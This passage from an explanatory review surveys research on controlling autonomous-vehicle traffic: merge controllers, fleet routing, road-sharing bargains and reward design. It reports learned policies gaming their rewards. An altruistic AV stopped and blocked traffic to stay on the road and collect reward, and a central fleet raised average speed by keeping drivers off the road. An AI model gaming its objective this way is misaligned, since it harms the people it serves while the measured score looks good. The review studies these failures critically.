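Cui and colleagues faced the same problem on a larger scale when they simulated a merge on Interstate 696, a congested highway in Michigan. They simplified the highway to a single lane, with 3.1 km before the merge and 5.1 km after it, and used the same traffic as in the small merge. At normal speeds, about 28 AVs are on this road at once, so they built a controller for 30.

That network has only 150 inputs and 30 outputs, but it is hard to train. One reason is the exponential growth in combinations described earlier, and Cui and colleagues give two more. First, the reward depends on every vehicle on the road, and most are too far from the merge for the controller's decisions there to affect them, so a good decision may be followed by a poor reward for unrelated reasons. Second, the reward comes late, because a car that has passed the merge needs another five minutes,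 or about 600 decision steps, to reach the end of the road and count towards outflow.

They trained the controller with two rewards. One was outflow, and the other, from the 2018 test problems, rewards vehicles for driving close to a target speed and penalises AVs for following too closely. They also tried a smaller task, in which the controller commands only the AVs inside a window around the junction and other AVs drive like people.

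| Control | Reward | Vehicles entering per hour | Outflow (vehicles per hour) | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | none | 2,185 | 937 | 59 |
| Up to 30 AVs, whole road | outflow | 562 | 367 | 70 |
| Up to 30 AVs, whole road | target speed | 1,165 | 638 | 54 |
| Window, policy trained there | outflow | 2,179 | 1,013 | 61 |
| Window, policy from the small merge | outflow | 2,171 | 1,017 | 61 |

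Both controllers for the whole road did worse than human traffic. With the outflow reward, only a quarter of the usual number of vehicles got onto the road, so the AVs were probably holding up the vehicles behind them near the entrance. Holding up traffic there can increase a reward for average speed, as it did on the small merge, but it doesn't increase a reward for outflow, which suggests that the training failed.

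Cui and colleagues got their best result from a policy trained only on the small merge. They applied it unchanged inside the window, where the road was about as long as the one it had trained on. It did as well as a policy trained from scratch in the window and cut training time by up to 80 per cent. With the target-speed reward, however, the window policies produced flows of 923 and 928 vehicles an hour, just below that of human traffic.

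Part of the 9 per cent gain over human drivers comes from slightly faster trips that finish before the simulation stops. About the same number of vehicles entered with and without the AVs, but a trip takes over eight minutes and each simulation lasts less than 17, so many vehicles are still on the road at the end. Cui and colleagues also tested only one window. A long highway would need several, and the vehicles that one controller lets through would become traffic for the next.

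### Committing the fleet's routes first

Routing is easier for a central planner, because it can decide once a minute what fraction of the fleet should take each road and leave the driving to the vehicles. The standard approach is Stackelberg routing, in which the planner first commits its fleet to certain routes and self-interested drivers then settle into a user equilibrium around it. The planner chooses the routes that will give the lowest total travel time after they have responded.

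In Pigou's example, suppose the planner controls a share β of the vehicles, up to one half, and sends them all down the wide road, which always takes an hour. The human drivers stay on the narrow road, which now takes 1 − β hours, and the average trip takes

β × 1 + (1 − β)² = 1 − β + β²

A fleet making up 10 per cent of traffic cuts the average travel time from 60 minutes to just under 55, which is more than a third of the possible saving. A fleet of 50 per cent reaches the system optimum of 45 minutes.

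A centrally controlled fleet can also be too small to reduce the average travel time. If the wide road takes 36 minutes instead of an hour, self-interested drivers put 60 per cent of the traffic on the narrow road and 40 per cent on the wide one, and every trip takes 36 minutes. When a planner sends a fleet of 20 per cent down the wide road, an equal number of human drivers switch to the narrow one, and every trip still takes 36 minutes. The average falls only once the fleet exceeds 40 per cent of traffic, because no human drivers are then left on the wide road to switch.

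Tim Roughgarden studied how a planner should use a limited fleet on parallel roads. His rule, largest latency first, finds the routing that minimizes total travel time, then fills the slowest roads in that routing with the planner's vehicles, because self-interested drivers avoid them. If the fleet makes up a fraction β of the traffic, total travel time is at most 1/β times the optimum. Controlling a quarter of the traffic therefore only guarantees a total within four times the optimum, but without a fleet there is no finite bound if travel times can rise steeply enough.

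### How many vehicles must comply

Sharon, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Traffic Optimization for a Mixture of Self-Interested and Compliant Agents*, calculate how large a fleet has to be to reach the system optimum. They call a vehicle compliant if the planner can influence its route. At the optimum, every route in use has the lowest marginal social cost, but a self-interested driver will stay on a route only if it is also the quickest. Sharon and colleagues calculate the most traffic that can travel on routes meeting both conditions, and the rest must be compliant. In Pigou's original example, only the narrow road meets both, and it carries half the traffic, so the minimum compliant share is 50 per cent.

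They applied this to six road networks that transport researchers often use as test cases:

| Network | Nodes | Minimum compliant share | Travel time saved at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 24 | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 74 | 19.7% | 3.0% |
| Anaheim | 416 | 19.8% | 1.8% |
| Chicago, simplified | 933 | 27.3% | 2.3% |
| Philadelphia | 13,389 | 49.6% | 3.4% |
| Chicago, detailed | 12,982 | 53.3% | 5.1% |

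The 13 per cent figure comes from a map with 24 nodes, and a real city is closer to the bottom of the table. Sharon and colleagues suggest that larger networks need more compliance because the optimum uses many more routes, while the number of those that are also the quickest grows more slowly. The two Chicago rows fit this pattern, with the required share nearly doubling when the map has more detail.

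These minimum shares also assume that the right vehicles comply. A planner who signs up a random 13 per cent of drivers in Sioux Falls may have too few on the trips where they are needed. A planner with fewer compliant vehicles than the minimum can still reduce congestion, but finding the best routes for those vehicles is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network.

The savings are modest. On the detailed Chicago map, the optimum takes 76 seconds off an average trip of 25 minutes, and in Anaheim it takes 14 seconds off a trip of less than 14 minutes. The savings are small partly because, under the travel-time formula, driving a road at full capacity takes only 15 per cent longer than driving an empty one. The formula describes a steady flow and leaves out the queues that grow while cars arrive faster than the road can carry them.

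### A planner that learns

*Learning How to Dynamically Route Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads* (Lazar, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) studies queues of that kind. Its model divides each road into cells that take a car one minute to cross in free-flowing traffic. A cell's capacity and the space in the next cell limit how many vehicles can move forward. Human drivers keep a headway of 2 seconds and AVs keep 1 second, so a road can carry more traffic when more of its vehicles are AVs.

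The simulated human drivers change their habits gradually. Every minute, the share of them choosing a route is updated by the rule

new share ∝ old share × exp(−ηℓ)

where ℓ is their estimate of the travel time and η sets how quickly they switch to faster routes. The central controller receives the number of human-driven vehicles and AVs in every cell, along with any lane closures, and decides what fraction of the AVs to send along each route. Its reward falls with every vehicle in the system, including those queueing to enter. Training took 40 million simulated minutes for each network, or about 76 years of traffic.

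One test used three routes from downtown Los Angeles to the San Fernando Valley. Based on the lengths and speed limits Lazar and colleagues give, the trip without traffic takes 15 minutes on the 110 and 101, 16 on the 10, 5 and 134, and 20 on the 10, 405 and 101. Self-interested drivers will use the 405 route only when the other two also take 20 minutes, so if traffic is heavy enough to need all three, queues form on the faster routes until every trip takes 20 minutes. A planner can send AVs along the 405 route before those queues form, and as long as the human drivers fit on the other two routes, they need only take 16 minutes. The AVs on the 405 route still take 20 minutes, no longer than if everyone had been self-interested, though each could save 4 minutes by switching.

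With a 60 per cent AV share and demand at 95 per cent of the roads' capacity, the learned controller came close to the best equilibrium that Lazar and colleagues could calculate. When the AVs chose routes like self-interested drivers, the queue at the entrance kept growing. In the model, this queue forms before the routes divide, so waiting in it gives nobody a reason to take the longer road. Lazar and colleagues then varied the AV share from 40 to 70 per cent with the same number of vehicles. At 40 and 50 per cent, fewer vehicles kept short headways, so traffic exceeded the roads' capacity and no routing could have prevented a queue. The queue under the controller was still only slightly longer than it would have been at the best equilibrium, while self-interested routing made it grow much faster.

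The controller has to clear the queues before it applies the best equilibrium, because a network that starts out jammed can stay jammed even after the fleet takes the ideal routes. It also has to cope with accidents, which in some tests closed a lane for about half an hour, once every 100 minutes on average.

A larger test used a network with 102 cells, four pairs of origins and destinations, and about 12,500 vehicles an hour in total. The network has 1,752 possible routes, so Lazar and colleagues limited the controller to the ten shortest for each pair. The controller again kept the queues stable. Queues grew steadily under self-interested routing and under an existing method that searches for good routes minute by minute.

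These gains look far larger than the 2 to 5 per cent in the study by Sharon and colleagues, probably mainly because Lazar and colleagues tested roads close to their limit, where a small loss of capacity creates a queue that never clears. They also tested far higher AV shares than any city has today. They trained and tested the controller with the same kind of simulated drivers, so its success depends on real people switching routes in roughly the same way.

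### What central control requires

Controlling speeds centrally requires a constant exchange of data. In the merge experiments, each AV would have to report its surroundings and receive an acceleration every half second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres. Wright and Horowitz found that their policy performed only slightly worse even when each message between AVs had an 80 per cent chance of being lost. But their AVs choose their own actions and always have their own sensor data. An AV that relies on central instructions can't choose an action when they don't arrive, unless it has a local policy as a backup.

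Computing time can also be a problem. On a small network of nine cells, Lazar and colleagues tried a controller that simulates the next four minutes of traffic and searches for the best routes. Using 12 processors, it took an average of 32 seconds to plan each minute of traffic, and the queues still grew. With a learned policy, the search happens during training and routes can then be computed within a millisecond, but Lazar and colleagues warn that their method may not scale to much larger networks.

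A central controller is also a single point of failure. A fault in the controller, or an attack on it, can affect the whole fleet at once, whereas a fault in one AV's software affects that AV and the traffic around it. The danger is greater when the controller sets speeds than when it sets routes, because an AV that loses contact can safely finish its trip on the last route it received. As a compromise, researchers running road tests on Interstate 24 had a central planner recommend speeds and let each car control its own acceleration.

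Someone also has to run the controller, and passengers have to accept it. Lazar and colleagues imagine a city working with the owner of a fleet that sells rides, perhaps through quickly changing tolls on each road. Sharon and colleagues expect the public to oppose compulsory tolls, and propose paying drivers to join a scheme that then charges them for the route they take. In either case, the planner has to find people willing to take a 20-minute route when a 16-minute one is open.

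A company that runs its own fleet has a different aim from a city. Suppose it controls 40 per cent of the vehicles in Pigou's original example. A city would send them all down the wide road, for an average trip of 45.6 minutes across all traffic. A company that wants only to minimise its own customers' total travel time would send half of them down the wide road, because it counts only the delay its vehicles cause each other. The average trip would then take 50.4 minutes, almost ten minutes less than the hour that everyone spends when each driver chooses alone.

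## The case that self-interested AVs are enough

In Pigou's example, a company that routes its fleet purely for its own customers still saves everyone else 12 minutes. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) go further in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, arguing that AVs need no common goal because vehicles that each pursue their own speed can settle into a pattern that benefits everyone on the road, including human drivers.

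Chen and colleagues point out that people mostly look after their own interests, and that AVs designed to regulate traffic often put themselves at a disadvantage. A buyer has little reason to choose a car that gives up time for strangers, and an owner might switch that feature off. If self-interested AVs reduced congestion, nobody would have to persuade, pay or compel owners to use altruistic ones.

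Chen and colleagues call this outcome collective rationality. Each side acts in its own interest, and both end up at least as well off as before.

### Dividing the road

The theory comes from a bargaining game that the same three researchers published in 2022. In the game, all human drivers together are one player and all AVs are the other. Each player claims a share of the road's width and wants its vehicles to travel as fast as possible.

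If the two claims add up to more than 1, the players have failed to agree, and their vehicles mix across all the lanes at a single speed, u*. If the claims add up to 1 or less, each class keeps to its own part of the road, and its speed depends on its density there. A class with a smaller share therefore travels more slowly.

Each class has a minimum share, the width at which it would travel just as fast separately as it does in mixed traffic:

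minimum share = density of the class over the whole road ÷ density at which that class travels at u*

The surplus is whatever remains after both classes have taken their minimum:

surplus = 1 − human drivers' minimum share − AVs' minimum share

If the surplus is positive, the two classes can divide it so that both go faster than they would in mixed traffic. A fraction λ of the surplus, between 0 and 1, goes to human drivers.

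A surplus can exist because AVs may follow each other more closely than they follow people. Suppose 60 human drivers and 60 AVs share a three-lane ring road 1,000 metres round, which gives them 3,000 metres of lane. Each vehicle takes up 7 metres, for its own length and a standstill gap, plus the distance it covers in its headway. That headway is 1.5 seconds for a human driver, 1.25 for an AV behind a human driver, and 1 for an AV behind another AV. In a random mixture, half the AVs follow another AV, and the vehicles fill the road at 49.4 km/h. At that speed they need:

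| | Lane needed when mixed (metres) | Lane needed when separate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 human drivers | 1,654 | 1,654 |
| 60 AVs | 1,346 | 1,243 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,897 |

The minimum shares are 55.1 and 41.4 per cent, which leaves a surplus of 3.4 per cent, or 103 metres. If the classes split it equally, the speed of human drivers rises to 51.4 km/h and that of AVs to 52.5 km/h.

Once the classes have divided the whole road, neither gains by changing its claim. Claiming more would bring back the slower mixed traffic, and claiming less would crowd its own vehicles. However, mixed traffic is also stable, because if one class claims the entire road, the other cannot divide it by changing its own claim. The theory therefore shows that a better arrangement exists and could last, but does not show whether drivers will reach it.

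Human drivers sometimes seem to cooperate. Chen, Li and Zhang (2024), in *Evidence and quantification of cooperation of driving agents in mixed traffic flow*, applied the theory to recordings of traffic on Interstate 80 in California. They found periods when cars and trucks separated to their mutual benefit, with cars getting 81 per cent of the surplus.

Real drivers choose lanes individually, though, and nobody bargains on behalf of their vehicle class. In the example, an AV that follows another AV instead of a human driver saves 3.4 metres, but every vehicle in the lane shares the benefit, so any one AV has little incentive to join a group.

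### Learning to group

Chen and colleagues simulated a ring road of the same size to find out whether individual AVs would group anyway. They tested four densities, from 15 to 43 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, with AV shares of 25, 50 and 75 per cent. Human drivers and AVs both followed the car ahead according to the Intelligent Driver Model, with the headways used in the example.

The AVs learned only when to change lane. Each one observed the position, speed, lane and type of every vehicle within 100 metres, and earned

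r = w₁ × own speed − w₂ × (1 if it changes lane, 0 if it does not)

where w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. The reward contains nothing for the speed of other vehicles. For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran the same traffic with AVs that changed lanes by the simulator's ordinary rule. These AVs also kept short headways, so any difference between the two comes from lane choice.

Learning raised the maximum flow by 90 vehicles an hour per lane at a 25 per cent AV share, 130 at 50 per cent and 98 at 75 per cent. These simulated gains are close to the theoretical gain of about 100 implied by the worked example.

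The vehicles also sorted themselves by type. In one 20-minute run with a 75 per cent AV share, AVs and human drivers began evenly mixed. About six minutes later, AVs were starting to occupy the middle and left lanes, and more human drivers were moving to the right. By the end, the two types shared only the middle lane, where the AVs travelled in a group. Chen and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. The AVs change lanes less often, which makes it easier for human drivers to move, and the human drivers respond by looking for lanes with fewer AVs.

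Traffic became more organised than in the comparison runs in every simulated case except the emptiest road with the fewest AVs, where vehicles had little to gain from organising. The correlation between this change and the surplus the theory predicted was 0.53, so the prediction accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation.

Chen and colleagues estimate that human drivers received 65 per cent of the surplus, and suggest that AV passengers may care less about speed because they can work or rest. This cannot explain the result, since the simulated AVs were rewarded for speed and had no passengers. A more likely reason is that going one metre per second faster takes 1.5 metres of extra space for a human driver but only 1 metre for an AV in a group. In the example, both classes reach the same speed, 51.8 km/h, when human drivers get 60 per cent of the surplus. Lane changes also push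 traffic towards equal speeds, because drivers leave slow lanes for faster ones.

### Did everyone benefit?

Collective rationality requires both AVs and human drivers to travel at least as fast as they would have without learning. Chen and colleagues relax this and count a simulation as a success if neither class is more than 4 per cent slower. All 12 combinations of density and AV share pass, but some fail under a stricter limit. Human drivers never lose more than 1 per cent of their speed, so the AVs have the larger losses, even though they were trained to pursue their own speed.

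Chen and colleagues consider a 4 per cent loss minor and attribute it to irregularities that the learned control introduces. But separating the classes raises speeds by only 5 per cent in the worked example, so a 4 per cent tolerance is large compared with the benefit they seek. The results are better evidence that self-interested AVs can increase flow than that everyone gains.

The reward is also not purely self-interested. Chen and colleagues say the lane-change penalty reflects the effect of lane changes on surrounding traffic, and their explanation of the grouping depends on AVs changing lanes less. Passengers may dislike frequent lane changes too, so a selfish car might have a similar penalty. But Chen and colleagues do not report results without the penalty.

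All the AVs belong to one imaginary company and use the same neural network, so each learned to drive among copies of itself. A rival manufacturer could sell a car that weaves between the groups, but the experiment included no such cars. Chen and colleagues leave competing manufacturers to future work.

They also exclude fully congested traffic, because their theory predicts that separation is unlikely to help there. A ring road gives vehicles unlimited time to sort themselves. At 60 km/h, a car covers 20 kilometres in a 20-minute run, and many motorway drivers would have left by then. An AV in the left lane would also have to cross the human drivers' lane to reach an exit on the right.

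### How closely AVs follow

The surplus in the example depends entirely on AVs following each other more closely than they follow human-driven cars. If they kept a headway of 1.25 seconds behind every vehicle, the minimum shares would add up to exactly 1 and separation would gain nothing. Chen and colleagues assume the shorter headway because AVs could communicate with each other. Although their AVs need no common goal, they rely on radio links, which Cui and colleagues avoided doing.

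Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, tested self-interested AVs without this advantage. They trained an AV to control its own acceleration, with rewards for safety, comfort, fuel economy, keeping its preferred gap and obeying the speed limit. They then simulated a line of vehicles that all aimed for a gap of 1.5 seconds, whether a human or software was driving:

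| AV share | Capacity (vehicles per hour) | Gain over human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,596 | – |
| 25% | 1,609 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 1,614 | 1.1% |
| 75% | 1,632 | 2.3% |
| 100% | 1,716 | 7.5% |

The gains stay very small until almost every vehicle is an AV. The gap the AVs aimed for made more difference. With only AVs on the road, capacity was 1,773 vehicles an hour when 60 per cent of them aimed for a 1-second gap, and 1,508 when 60 per cent aimed for 2 seconds. That difference of 265 is more than twice the gain from replacing every human driver.

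Existing cars show the same sensitivity. *Platoon Fundamental Diagram estimation can be Markovian* (Makridis, 2024) found that lines of cars using adaptive cruise control had roughly 90 per cent more capacity at the shortest headway setting than at a long one. An owner who chooses a long setting because it feels safer is acting in their own interest, but reduces the number of cars the road can carry.

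AVs on real roads only partly match the assumption in the ring experiment. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) used recordings of AVs and human drivers to estimate how each follows the vehicle ahead. At 72 and 108 km/h, AVs kept shorter headways than people. At 36 km/h they kept longer headways, so adding AVs reduced the flow when the road was busiest. The comparison between speeds is imperfect because much of the high-speed data came from motorways, where people and AVs may both drive differently.

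Grouping AVs let more vehicles through in steady traffic, which supports Chen and colleagues, but it also made the traffic less stable. Lyu and colleagues calculated how much a slow variation in speed would grow from the front to the back of a line of 100 vehicles in which many AVs followed one another. At 36 km/h, it grew by a factor of about 3.5 or more in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Grouping therefore needs AVs that damp these variations, but rewarding a car for its own speed does not directly encourage it to protect the drivers behind.

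### When self-interest gets in the way

An AV that changes lanes to go faster may also leave a group. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (Mu, Zhang and Park, 2026) compared AVs that changed lanes mainly to gain speed with AVs trained on a shared reward for travelling in groups. When AVs made up half the vehicles, 70 per cent of the speed-seeking AVs travelled in groups, compared with 89 per cent of those trained on the shared reward. Estimated capacity was 1,809 vehicles an hour per lane with the speed-seeking AVs and 1,909 with the shared-reward AVs, although average speeds were almost identical.

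This comparison does not refute Chen and colleagues, because the speed-seeking AVs followed a fixed rule and could not learn that staying in a group might benefit them later. AVs that followed a simple rule to look for groups achieved three-quarters of the gain in capacity without any learning. Mu and colleagues also simulated only 24 vehicles on three kilometres of road and inferred capacity from the spacing between vehicles, so they did not test whether a busy road would carry the extra traffic.

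Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), two of whom belonged to the group behind the ring experiment, later studied the bargaining itself in *Sharing the Road*. They had a language model negotiate for each class over up to five rounds, and told each negotiator either to claim as much road as possible or to seek a fair division. Two aggressive negotiators agreed in 32 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for two fair-minded ones. Fair-minded negotiators sometimes conceded too much and left part of the road unclaimed, but they reached an efficient agreement in 73 per cent of trials, compared with 31 per cent for aggressive ones.

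Real vehicles do not negotiate this way, and the result depends on how one language model interpreted its instructions. Still, it illustrates the gap in the theory, which is that two sides can fail to agree on a division that would benefit both, especially if each tries to get the larger part.

In everyday driving, such conflicts may be uncommon. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) analysed 7,636 lane changes recorded by sensors on Waymo's AVs in American cities. Social dilemmas, in which a driver does better if both vehicles cooperate than if neither does but has a reason not to cooperate, arose in about 4 per cent of cases for the vehicle changing lane and 11 per cent for the vehicle behind it. These figures cover only the two vehicles involved, so they leave out any wave that the lane change sends back through traffic. The recordings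 also contain no lane changes between two AVs.

Self-interest is most likely to work where cooperation benefits everyone, as it can when vehicles group by lane. On Pigou's two roads, by contrast, nobody gains by taking the wide one. In simulated city routing, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) reports shorter average trips for both AVs and human drivers when the AVs' reward also includes a social component.

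## How much weight a vehicle should give to others

Both altruistic and self-interested AVs reduced congestion in simulation. To see how much altruism adds, Cui and colleagues trained AVs for the same merge with several versions of the reward. The versions differed in the weight on the AV's own time, the weight on the average speed of all traffic, and whether the AV earned a 20-point bonus for leaving the road.

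| Weight on own time | Weight on all traffic | Exit bonus | Outflow (vehicles per hour) | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | – | – | 1,558 | 26 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 1,750 | 58 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 1,772 | 57 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | none | 1,622 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 1,791 | 57 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 1,797 | 58 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 20 | 1,741 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 1,750 | 56 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 1,745 | 47 |
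| 0 | 1 | none | 271 | 6 |

Purely self-interested AVs let through 192 more vehicles an hour than human drivers did. The best mixture, with a weight of 0.2 on all traffic, let through another 47, but those AVs also had the exit bonus. Self-interested AVs with the same bonus let through 1,772 vehicles an hour, only 25 fewer than the best mixture, so the change in weight accounts for about a tenth of the total gain.

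Even that tenth is uncertain. Each AV result comes from the best of three training runs, and outflow doesn't change smoothly with the weight. It falls by 56 vehicles an hour between weights of 0.2 and 0.3, then rises by 10 between 0.3 and 0.5. These changes probably reflect chance in training. The table is good evidence that AVs trained to get off the road quickly reduce congestion at a merge, but weak evidence that they need to give any weight to other vehicles.

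Self-interest probably works here because the AV and the drivers behind it benefit from much the same behavior. An AV that reaches the merge too fast has to brake hard or stop, which delays it and starts a wave. Easing off early avoids both, and on a single-lane road nobody can overtake and take the gap.

The exit bonus mattered more than the weight. With a weight of 0.1 on all traffic, the bonus raised outflow from 1,622 to 1,791. With all the weight on others, the bonus determined whether the policy was useful or disastrous.

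### The AV that stopped

With no weight on its own time and no exit bonus, an AV can earn more reward just by staying on the road, and Cui and colleagues think that training can get stuck on this behavior early. Under the resulting policy, they saw an AV stop at some point and let the merging cars pass at full speed, because fast cars raise the average speed. The drivers behind the AV could not move. Only 271 vehicles an hour left the road, probably most of them from the ramp, which supplied 200 an hour.

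The policy was poor even by the measure it had trained on. Average speed was under 6 km/h, against 47 km/h for AVs with the same altruistic reward and an exit bonus. So the AV had found a small, reliable gain early in training and never improved on it, rather than finding a way to score highly at everyone's expense.

The centrally controlled fleet, by contrast, did score highly, raising average speed to 70 km/h by keeping cars from entering the road. In a run of about 17 minutes, some 390 vehicles got onto the road, compared with 480 when humans drove all the cars. The roughly 90 drivers still waiting to enter had the worst trips of anyone, but the average did not include them.

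A reward for the common good therefore has to include people who have not yet reached the road, as the reward in Lazar and colleagues' routing study did. Outflow includes them indirectly, but it does not measure who is waiting. A policy could hold 200 ramp drivers an hour at a standstill to keep 2,000 others moving and still score well. Minimizing the longest delay of any vehicle would prevent this. Cui and colleagues mention that objective as an alternative but did not train with it.

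### Altruism as an angle

Other work on merging describes altruism as an angle, φ. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, took the idea from social psychology, where researchers use it to measure how people divide rewards between themselves and others:

reward = own reward × cos φ + others' reward × sin φ

At φ = 0° the AV is purely self-interested, at 45° it weighs itself and others equally, and at 90° it considers only others. The weight on others divided by the weight on itself is tan φ, so an AV that gives others a tenth of the weight it gives itself has an angle of about 6°.

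Toghi and colleagues simulated a motorway with 4 AVs, 20 human drivers and one more vehicle trying to merge from a ramp. They arranged the traffic so that this vehicle could merge safely only if all the AVs helped. In a typical successful merge, one AV slows down and changes lane to open a gap while the others speed up to make room ahead. Vehicles in this simulator cannot stop, so one that fails to merge hits the barrier at the end of the ramp.

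They then trained AVs at many different angles, and an angle between the extremes produced the fewest crashes and failed merges. AVs that gave no weight to others left no gap, and human drivers on the ramp failed to merge in most tests. *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (2021), a companion study by the same group, suggests that too much altruism can interfere with learning to drive. In that study, a strongly altruistic AV held back the traffic behind it until the car on the ramp had merged safely, whereas a weakly altruistic one braked briefly, then sped up and passed. The car on the ramp merged both times, but the strongly altruistic AV gave up more of its own progress.

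The results also depended on which vehicles the AVs gave weight to. When they gave weight to other AVs but none to human drivers, a human on the ramp still failed to merge in most tests. When they gave weight to both groups, only 12 per cent of attempts failed, and both AVs and human drivers travelled further on average than they did when the AVs were self-interested. When just one of the AVs was altruistic, 74 per cent of attempts failed, largely because the researchers had chosen situations that one AV could not resolve alone.

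These experiments are weaker evidence about congestion than the word "altruism" suggests. Each AV received a bonus when the vehicle on the ramp merged, and Toghi and colleagues note that this bonus had roughly ten times the influence of the other reward terms. The AVs were mostly learning to let one particular car merge. The best angle was the one that minimised crashes and failed merges, which are nearly the same event in this simulator, and traffic flow played no part in choosing it. The AVs also shared their observations by radio, so each had more information than its own sensors provided.

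### Why a shared reward is hard to learn from

The group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków has compared a wider range of goals in city routing. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 commuters in Csömör, a small town in Hungary, each with a choice of three routes. After 1,000 simulated days, 377 of the commuters switched to AVs, which spent 3,000 days learning while the remaining humans kept their habits. Then both the AVs and the humans learned for another 2,000 days. The table gives the change in average travel time from the days before the AVs arrived, so negative figures are improvements.

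| Objective | What the AV's reward counts | AVs | Human drivers | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | own time | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Social | half own time, half everyone's average | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Collaborative | half own time, half the AVs' average | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Competitive | own time, with a bonus for slower human trips | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic | everyone's average only | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
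| Malicious | slower human trips only | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The first four objectives sound very different and gave almost the same result. Putting half the weight on everyone's average travel time did next to nothing for human drivers. Putting all of it there lengthened AV trips by 23 per cent and made traffic as a whole 7 per cent slower, although the speed of traffic as a whole was the only thing these AVs earned rewards for. (The price of altruism is not always so high. In a Manhattan network that Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *RouteRL*, used to demonstrate their simulator, AVs had shorter average trips than human drivers under every objective tested.)

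The altruistic AVs in Csömör probably failed because their reward barely reflected their own choices. Each AV's reward averaged the trip times of vehicles that set out within five minutes of it, often 200 or more. If an AV took a quieter road and saved 200 others a total of 20 seconds, the average improved by a tenth of a second. Many other AVs were trying out routes on the same day, which also moved the average. An AV might make a good choice on a day when the others made the average worse, and learn to avoid that choice. AVs that put some weight on their own travel time had a much clearer signal from it, and mostly followed that signal.

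When many decisions produce one result, it is hard to tell which of them helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Traffic is a difficult case because no single choice is bad in itself, as Tumer, Welch and Agogino (2008) point out in *Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion*. Leaving home at eight o'clock causes congestion only if too many other people do the same.

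The problem can make a shared reward almost useless. In a 2006 NASA conference paper by Tumer and Agogino, simulated drivers learned when to leave for work and, in a second experiment, which route to take. Random choices achieved 62 to 64 per cent of the best possible performance. Drivers rewarded for the performance of the whole system reached 63 to 68 per cent, barely better than chance. Those with purely local rewards reached 48 to 72 per cent, sometimes worse than chance. Drivers whose rewards were designed to reflect their individual effect on the whole system reached 93 to 96 per cent.

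### Rewarding an AV for its own effect

To isolate one vehicle's effect, researchers can run the same traffic twice, once with the vehicle and once without it. The marginal-cost reward uses the difference:

r = −(own travel time) − β × (delay added to others)

The delay added to others is the total travel time of all the other vehicles when the AV is present, minus their total when it is absent and everyone else makes the same choices. The weight β sets how much this delay counts in the AV's choices. At β = 0 the AV is self-interested, and at β = 1 it values a second of anyone else's time as much as a second of its own. This is the marginal social cost from the theory of route choice, measured in a simulator rather than calculated from a formula.

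An example comes from *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which tested this reward on a small network with two roads. One road is shorter, but its traffic has to give way where the two meet. Three of the AVs, here called A, B and C, set out in that order. A and C take the longer road, which has priority, and B takes the shorter one. Removing each of them in turn gives these delays, in seconds:

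| | Caused by A | Caused by B | Caused by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to A | – | 0 | 0 |
| Delay to B | 21 | – | 9.6 |
| Delay to C | 0 | 1.2 | – |
| Total | 21 | 1.2 | 9.6 |

C sets out after B but still delays it, because B has to wait for C at the junction. If all three trips took 60 seconds, each AV's self-interested reward would be −60. With β = 1, the rewards would be −81 for A, −61.2 for B and −69.6 for C, so A would have much more reason than B or C to try something else.

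Suppose another route would take A 65 seconds but delay the others by only 2 seconds in total. A's reward is −60 − 21β if it stays on its current route and −65 − 2β if it switches, so switching is better when 19β is more than 5, or β is above about 0.26. At β = 1, A switches, and total travel time falls by 14 seconds. At β = 0.1, A stays, because it gives up a second of its own time only if that saves other people at least ten seconds.

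The idea of removing one participant is older than its use for AVs. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed it in work on routing data through computer networks, where adding a link can slow everything down just as adding a road can. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* compares the performance of the whole system with its performance if one participant "had never existed", and calls the result the wonderful life utility. Later researchers mostly say difference reward. If the aim is to minimise total travel time, then

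difference reward = −(total time with the vehicle) + (total time without it)

Only the first total includes the vehicle's own trip. Both include everyone else's trips, so the difference is the vehicle's own time plus the delay it adds to others, both with a minus sign, which is the marginal-cost reward with β = 1.

A change of route that improves a vehicle's difference reward by 14 seconds also improves the total by exactly 14 seconds, because the total without the vehicle does not depend on its route. Most of the random variation caused by other vehicles is also the same in both totals and cancels out. This matters more as the number of vehicles grows. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* simulates people choosing which night of the week to go out, and finds that a reward based on everyone's enjoyment becomes harder to learn from as the group gets larger, while the difference reward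 is much less affected. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) also found that rewards of this type outperformed a reward shared by the whole team.

### When altruism helps an AV find its own best route

On the two-road network, the best outcome is for everyone to take the shorter road. Self-interested drivers end up doing this too, so nobody has to give anything up. The simulation had 22 commuters, all human at first. After 200 days, 10 of them switched to AVs and began to learn routes with three standard algorithms.

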